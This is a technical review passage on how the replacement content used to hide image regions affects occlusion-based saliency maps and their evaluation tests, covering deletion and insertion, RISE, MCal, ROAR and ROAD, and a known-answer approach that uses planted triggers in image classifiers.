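Weighting gave mixed results in a deletion test that Qiu and colleagues ran on two networks and two datasets, where a lower score is better. For the sliding patch, it improved the score in one of the four cases, from 0.179 to 0.152, and made it worse in the other three. RISE improved slightly on ImageNet, for example from 0.116 to 0.113, but got worse on the other dataset. Both methods improved in a version of the test that Qiu and colleagues weighted by the same normality score, but that version is hardly an independent check.

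RISE failed completely on about 7% of photographs, usually because the object filled the frame, and produced nearly the same map whatever the picture showed. Weighting gave its clearest gain on these images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised the share of their maps whose highest point lay on the object from 79% to 95%.

In a study with 39 people, most choices favoured the weighted maps, but Qiu and colleagues had picked the images from those where the two maps visibly differed. People also can't see what a classifier relies on, so their preference is weak evidence of accuracy. Training the second network is also slow, taking 144 hours on four graphics cards for ImageNet.

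### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues argue that retraining and new architectures are often unnecessary because the bias is superficial enough to correct in the network's final scores. In their motivating example, a vision transformer finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches elsewhere in the scan, leaving the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Transformers can evidently have this bias too when researchers paint over patches instead of deleting them.

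Their method, MCal, works as follows:

1. Hide random patches in a set of images and record the network's logits z.
2. Record the class that the network predicts for each untouched image.
3. Find the matrix W and the vector b for which the corrected logits Wz + b best predict that class from the altered image.
4. Do this separately for each share of hidden patches, from 0/16 to 15/16.
5. Use the corrected scores in LIME, SHAP or another method.

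The network stays unchanged, and fitting one correction took no more than five seconds. The correction has only 20 adjustable numbers for the four classes of brain scans, but it would have about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so fitting it to a small set of images could lead to overfitting. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a correction with fewer adjustable numbers for such cases.

On medical images, text and tables, MCal often left less measured bias than retraining and often beat a transformer altered to ignore the hidden patches, though it was not always the best method. Using the same correction regardless of the proportion of patches hidden usually did worse than retraining, so much of MCal's advantage seems to come from fitting a separate correction for each proportion. The corrected networks were more accurate on altered images, and LIME gave less importance to the borders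 of the brain scans.

How much the correction can change a map depends on its form. If it only adds a constant b_c to the logit of class c, every position of a sliding patch gets the same adjustment:

corrected importance = z_c − (z′_c + b_c) = old importance − b_c

The ranking of the regions stays the same unless the matrix W, which mixes in the logits of other classes, reorders them. The correction depends only on the logits and the share of hidden patches, so it treats a crossword-like pattern and a solid block the same way if they hide the same share of patches and give the same logits.

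MCal's target is also a problem, because MCal learns to recover the prediction for the untouched image even when the hidden patches contained the only evidence for it. In the earlier example of the perfect tumour classifier, if half the scans show a tumour and each patch is hidden with probability ½, one in three scans with no visible tumour has a hidden one. The best correction therefore raises the probability of "tumour" for these scans from 0 to ⅓, and the importance of the tumour patch falls from 1 to ⅔. If each patch were hidden with probability 1/16, the corrected probability would be 1/17. These are sensible estimates of whether the patient has a tumour, but the original classifier had no bias to correct.

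The method only partly avoids the objection to retraining, because the map now explains the network and its correction together. But the correction is small enough to inspect, and a researcher can compare the maps with and without it. The method also works on models whose weights are secret, as long as the owner reveals the class scores. Sridhar and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini, but only on written medical questions, so the experiment doesn't test how a model that reads both text and images reacts to a hole in a picture.

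## How the replacement changes tests of saliency maps

Researchers cannot directly observe which pixels a trained network relied on, so they judge saliency maps by indirect tests. The most common tests also hide parts of the image and need something to replace them with. A map can therefore score well because it highlights the pixels the network relied on, or because it was made with a replacement similar to the test's.

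### The deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test, also known as pixel flipping or MoRF (most relevant first), works like this:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their importance in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original image is left.
4. Plot the probabilities as a curve and measure the area under it.

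In the deletion test, a good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts with a fully replaced image and restores the original pixels, most important first. A good map then makes the probability rise early, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal regions, and a map ranks them face, body, ball, grass. The probabilities below are invented.

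| Share of the image replaced (deletion) or restored (insertion) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.25 for deletion and 0.775 for insertion. A map with the opposite ranking would get 0.775 for deletion and 0.25 for insertion. Insertion produces the same images as hiding the least relevant regions first, but in reverse order, so some papers report it as LeRF or LIF (least relevant or least influential first).

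### A test that favours its own replacement

The black beetle on white ground shows how the test's replacement can decide the winner. The classifier subtracts the beetle's brightness from the ground's. A map made with a black box ranks the ground first, and one made with a white box ranks the beetle first. If each region covers half the image, the deletion test gives these results:

| Replacement in the test | Scores with the ground hidden first | Area | Scores with the beetle hidden first | Area |
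|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Mid-grey | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| White | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Each map scores best in the deletion test that uses its own replacement colour. The same is true for every linear model. Replacing pixel i lowers the score by w_i(x_i − a_i), whatever else is hidden, and the area under the deletion curve is smallest when the pixels that cause the largest drops are replaced first. An occlusion map made one pixel at a time with the replacement a ranks the pixels by these drops, so no other map can give a smaller area in a deletion test with the same replacement.

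*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all give the best possible ranking in a linear model when the replacement is zero. It also claims that the plain gradient is best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The sign of that result seems to be wrong. Such noise raises a pixel by ½ on average, which adds w_i/2 to the score, where w_i is the pixel's weight. The smallest area therefore comes from starting with the lowest weights, not the highest. The paper's broader point, that the best ranking depends on the replacement, still holds.

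In a real network, a saliency map has an advantage when the test uses the same replacement as the map, but it does not always score best. For example, Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainted maps scored better than their grey and blurred ones in a deletion test that replaced pixels with zeros.

### RISE with five replacements

In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) studied how much saliency maps and their tests depend on the replacement for hidden regions. They used a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet and made their maps with RISE, which averages thousands of random masks.

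Two runs of RISE on the same image differ by chance, so the researchers first checked whether its maps were stable. They ran it three times on each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, using the published settings except for up to 32,768 masks instead of 8,000. They counted a map as stable if the L2 distance between runs, the square root of the summed squared differences, was below 2,000. Only 389 of the photographs passed.

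That number depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set it at the peak of the histogram of distances, where many images are likely to fall close to it on either side, and checked by eye that it gave good results. The threshold of 2,000 also looks rather strict. Two maps of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart, so the values must have been on a larger scale. If they ran from 0 to 255, a distance of 2,000 means a typical difference of about 9 per pixel, or 3.5% of the range.

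The instability is real for some images, and the formula for RISE helps to explain it. Suppose the score is 1 under every mask. The value of a pixel is then the number of masks that left it visible, divided by the expected number pN. This varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√((1 − p) / (pN))

if one ignores the soft edges of the masks. With p = 0.5 and 8,000 masks, that is 0.011. The map contains nothing except this scatter, but a colour scale stretched to the full range makes it look like a pattern. Dividing by the actual number of masks instead of the expected one would remove it.

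A photograph of several goldfish fits this explanation. At p = 0.5, at least one fish is nearly always visible, so the score stays high, and Brunke and colleagues' runs never agreed. At p = 0.1 the runs did agree, but only after almost all 32,768 masks. Changing the grid from 3 to 7 cells across produced maps with more separate peaks. It made the runs agree more for one photograph but less for another.

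They then made maps with five replacements: black, mid-grey, white, the colour that becomes zero after preprocessing, and a blur with σ = 10. They used only images whose maps were stable. Changing the replacement changed how many of the people RISE highlighted in one photograph, and moved the emphasis from a bird's left wing to its feet in another. These are selected examples, with no count of how often the maps changed that much.

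Finally, they compared RISE with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the responses of a network's last convolutional layer. When the deletion test used the preprocessed zero as the replacement, Grad-CAM did better on a photograph of a chimpanzee and RISE did better on one of a beacon. Both results could be right, since each method may explain some photographs better than the other. The results for a photograph of a flamingo are more troubling, because Grad-CAM did better with the preprocessed zero and RISE did better with the blur, although the photograph, the network and both maps were the same. With the blur, RISE also did better when the most relevant pixels were replaced first but worse when the least relevant ones were.

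RISE's deletion result was better when the test used the blur than when it used the preprocessed zero used to make its map. Brunke and colleagues conclude that RISE got no benefit from a test that matched its own replacement. That doesn't follow from the comparison, because a blur may lower the probability faster for every map. The proper check is whether RISE gains on a rival map when the test uses RISE's replacement. It did not for the flamingo, but that is only one photograph.

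They conclude that the available perturbation methods "should not be used in practice", which is broader than the evidence supports. The evidence comes from one network and one way of making masks, and the reversals come from single photographs. The finding about stability does not apply to a sliding patch, which uses no random masks and so gives the same map every time if the replacement is fixed. The results do show that a single RISE map is not dependable until a second run confirms it, and that a test with only one replacement cannot settle which of two maps is better.

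### Eleven replacements and two requirements

Picard and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale, with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs in their first experiment. Their eleven replacements were:

- zero, a random colour, the mean colour of the dataset, its median colour, and the mean colour of the image;
- noise from a uniform distribution and noise from a Gaussian one;
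- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area;
- two scrambled versions of the image, made by splitting it into waves and shuffling either their strengths or their phases, which determine where the waves line up.

The ranking of the methods by deletion changed greatly with the replacement, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The ranking by insertion changed less, especially for the ResNet-50.

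They do not take this steadiness as a sign of quality. They measured how unusual an altered image is for the network by the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data on this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The shape of the curves explains much of the difference. A good map makes the deletion curve fall while the photograph is still almost intact, but it makes the insertion curve rise while most of the image is still replacement, so a better map's insertion score depends more on unusual images.

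Picard and colleagues judged a replacement by whether it removes information and whether it keeps the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the logits fell. None of the eleven replacements did well on both criteria, and those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. The two measures are not fully independent, though, because a strange fill can lower the logits by disturbing the network, and the logit measure would count that drop as removed information.

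They also gave the network images that contained only replacement content. The network often assigned these images to a class with high confidence, which means that many of the replacements are far from neutral.

### A replacement built from the network

Their proposed remedy is a replacement made for each network, an image that produces zeros in its penultimate layer. The last layer of a classifier multiplies these values by weights and adds a constant for each class, so only the constants remain. To keep the image reasonably natural, they fix the strengths of its waves at the average for the dataset and adjust only the phases φ:

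minimise ‖ g(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})) ‖²

Here r holds the fixed strengths, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and g is the network up to its penultimate layer. The resulting images differ a good deal between networks, which supports the claim that no single image is empty for all networks.

This replacement offered a better compromise between the two requirements than existing replacements, partly because of its design. Zeros in the penultimate layer directly reduce the logits. They also limit the distance to the training data, which cannot exceed the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. However, both properties apply to the complete replacement image, while the deletion test pastes pieces of it next to pieces of a photograph, and the network may respond to the combination or to the borders. The constants in the last layer may also favour some classes. Most importantly,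 a good result on these two measures doesn't show that the test now ranks maps correctly.

### Inpainting inside the test

Picard and colleagues argue that using a generative model to keep the image realistic after pixels are removed can give a correct saliency map a poor score. Their familiar example is a network that classifies a photograph of a husky by the snow around it. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test hides the snow first. A diffusion model then fills the gap with new snow, the probability hardly changes, and the map scores poorly. When the test reaches the dog, the diffusion model replaces it with more snow, which adds evidence that the photograph did not contain.

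In another of their examples, one map selected pixels at random and the other selected them in a structured pattern. The diffusion model rebuilt nearly the same picture from both, so the deletion test could not distinguish between the maps. Hiding larger connected regions would make this less likely, but the model would still restore the snow as long as some of it stayed visible.

An inpainter can restore what was hidden, as LaMa did with the rose hips. This problem is more damaging in a test than in the maps themselves. A researcher who suspects an inpainted map can compare it with other maps, but a test that uses the same kind of inpainter may give the map a better score because of the inpainter's mistake.

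### Breast scans and values outside the normal range

Medical scans make the problem of strange fills easy to measure. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested saliency maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset had 1,022 single-breast scans, 116 of them in the test set. The maps came from gradients and attention weights, not from occlusion, so only the test replaced image regions.

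The study compared four ways of hiding patches in scans that had been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first two replaced patches with "black" (−10) and "white" (10), both outside the range of values in the test set. The third used the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, works much like deleting tokens. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random ranking and the two best methods.

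| Way of hiding patches | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best map beats a random one by only 0.009 with black patches, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. With black patches, even the random ranking brings average confidence close to one third, which is what to expect from a three-class network that can no longer distinguish the scans. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are, so using a better map to place them makes little difference.

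Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the two methods in the table. They swap places, but the differences are at most 0.010 and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The paper also reports an area for another method, GMAR, of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, for what appears to be the same test. There is much stronger evidence that the replacement changes the gap between good maps and random ones.

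They attribute the poor separation to replacing patches with fixed intensities. But replacing patches with the lowest value in the scan, which is also a single intensity, gives a gap of 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking. The black and white patches probably did poorly mainly because their intensities were far outside the normal range. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, which does not invalidate the comparison, because a map should explain a mediocre network too. However, the comparison covers only one small dataset and one network.

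### Retraining the network

Another fix is to keep the strange fill and train a new network on images that contain it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They make maps for all the training and test images, replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They then measure its accuracy, which should drop sharply if the maps are good.

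An experiment with random pixels illustrates the argument for retraining. When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the information that a classifier needs was therefore still present, and the original network failed largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

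Under ROAR, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine several noisy gradient maps, did much better. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion maps. The complete benchmark required 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each, or 2,700 training runs.

The larger problem is that ROAR tests what a new network can learn, not what the original one used. For the car model that looks only at the left headlight, a correct map ranks that light first. But when that light is removed, the retrained network learns to use the right one, and its accuracy stays at 100%. An incorrect map that ranks the right light first gets the same result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide a drop, so they test several levels of removal. This shows when all copies of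 the evidence are gone, but not which copy the original model used.

### When the hole gives away the class

Retraining can also cause errors, because the new network can learn from the shape of the covered regions. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with grey. The retrained network can still classify every image correctly from which side is grey, so the good map fails the test.

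Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side of the equation is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the test is meant to measure, and I(M; C) is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can cancel the effect of the shape, but it is zero if the network can recover the mask from the image, which the network can nearly always do when the fill is constant.

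The masks themselves can leak information about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks from one gradient-based method, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that is hard to recognise, which they call noisy linear imputation. It sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

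hidden pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12

If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the hidden pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the equations depend on each other, so a computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise then makes the smoothness of the filled-in pixels harder to detect.

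Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods under different versions of the test and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Agreement with a constant fill | Agreement with the noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
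| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The researchers dropped retraining because it hardly changed the ranking any more. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds to test one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. ROAD also avoids the headlight problem because it tests the original network.

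### A preference for solid blocks

Tests can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report such a bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They ran ROAR on bird photographs with two pixel rankings that use no information about the network. With one ranking, ROAR removes scattered random pixels, and with the other it removes a single random rectangle.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy with random pixels removed | Accuracy with a random rectangle removed |
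|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.659 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 0.053 |

A rectangular gap destroys image structure that scattered gaps leave mostly visible, so it lowers the network's accuracy more. Because the test gives a better score for lower accuracy, the rectangle looks like a far better explanation, although neither pattern contains any information about the network.

Song and colleagues then smoothed real saliency maps with a Gaussian blur, which makes their high-ranked pixels more connected. The score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, so they conclude that a better score does not prove that a map is more informative.

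This is correct, but the smoothing experiment has another possible explanation. If a map is a noisy estimate of what matters, averaging neighbouring pixels may make its ranking more accurate without adding any information. The rectangle is more convincing evidence because it has no ranking to improve. The bias probably also favours occlusion over pixel-by-pixel gradients, because a patch or a coarse grid makes a map smooth from the start.

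### Combining the two orders

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to make the rating of a saliency map independent of the replacement used in the test. In one example, they compared integrated gradients (IG), plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. They filled the hidden regions with either patches from training images or content generated by a diffusion model.

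| Replacement in the test | Regions hidden first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Most important | IG | LRP | Plain gradients |
| Training images | Least important | LRP | Plain gradients | IG |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Plain gradients | IG |
| Diffusion model | Least important | IG | LRP | Plain gradients |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two versions of the test and last in the other two. Changing the order of removal has the same effect on this ranking as changing the replacement.

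To compare replacements, Blücher and colleagues hide random regions and track the probability of the original class. The area under the resulting curve is their R-OMS score, and they regard a high score as a sign of reliable images. The choice of replacement affected the score most, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. As with the FID, however, an inpainter that restores the hidden content would also score well.

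The same random curve is also the standard against which any map has to prove itself. If a replacement lowers the probability quickly wherever it goes, even a poor map gets a small deletion area. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

symmetric relevance gain = area with the least important first − area with the most important first

For the dog, the gain is 0.775 − 0.25 = 0.525. If a different fill lowered both areas by 0.1, the gain would stay the same. They report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of replacement, regions and network.

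Picard and colleagues computed the gain with ten replacements and twelve methods, and the ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement. They suspect that the earlier study lacked replacements that remove a lot of information. The beetle example shows that subtraction can't fully solve the problem. When the test uses black, the map that ranks the ground first has a gain of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the map that ranks the beetle first has a gain of −0.5. With white, the two values swap. Subtraction removes an effect that a replacement has on every map, but switching between black and white changes which region appears to hold the evidence.

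### Tests with a known answer

One way to avoid this circularity is to build a case in which the important region is known in advance. Hooker and colleagues did this with artificial data before they applied ROAR to photographs. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the class. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

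They count this as a success for retraining, but all 16 numbers also contained a shared disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 numbers without a signal to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so the original model probably did rely on those 12. The known answer described which numbers in the data contained a signal, not which ones the model used, so the test without retraining may have given the correct result for the model.

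Something similar is possible with images that a program draws. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) presents a collection of artificial birds from which a researcher can remove single parts, such as a beak. The change in the network's output then gives the importance of that part, with no grey box or guessed background. If the training images include birds with missing parts, the altered bird is not unusual for the network. Comparing whole parts instead of pixels also avoids some of the preference for solid blocks.

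Researchers can test saliency maps on ordinary photographs by planting a trigger. They add a small sticker to some of the training images, change the label of those images to "school bus", and train the network until it gives that label to anything with the sticker on it. A saliency map for "school bus" should then mark the sticker. The correct replacement for the sticker is also known, because the researchers have the original photograph. The difference between the "school bus" scores with and without the sticker is the true effect of adding it.

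The choice of replacement can make an occlusion map miss the trigger. If the trigger is a plain black sticker, covering it with a black patch would leave its pixels unchanged, so the map would not highlight it. A researcher could repeat the test with the same trigger in several colours to see which replacements fail to reveal it.

Triggers of this kind are unusually easy to find with a sliding patch because the evidence is in one small area, has a large effect and has no substitute elsewhere in the image. A method that finds the sticker may still miss two goldfish when either one is enough for the classification, or a texture spread over a whole animal. Artificial birds are closer to real objects, but their scenes are much simpler than photographs, and removing one part at a time can also miss evidence that is repeated or spread across several parts.
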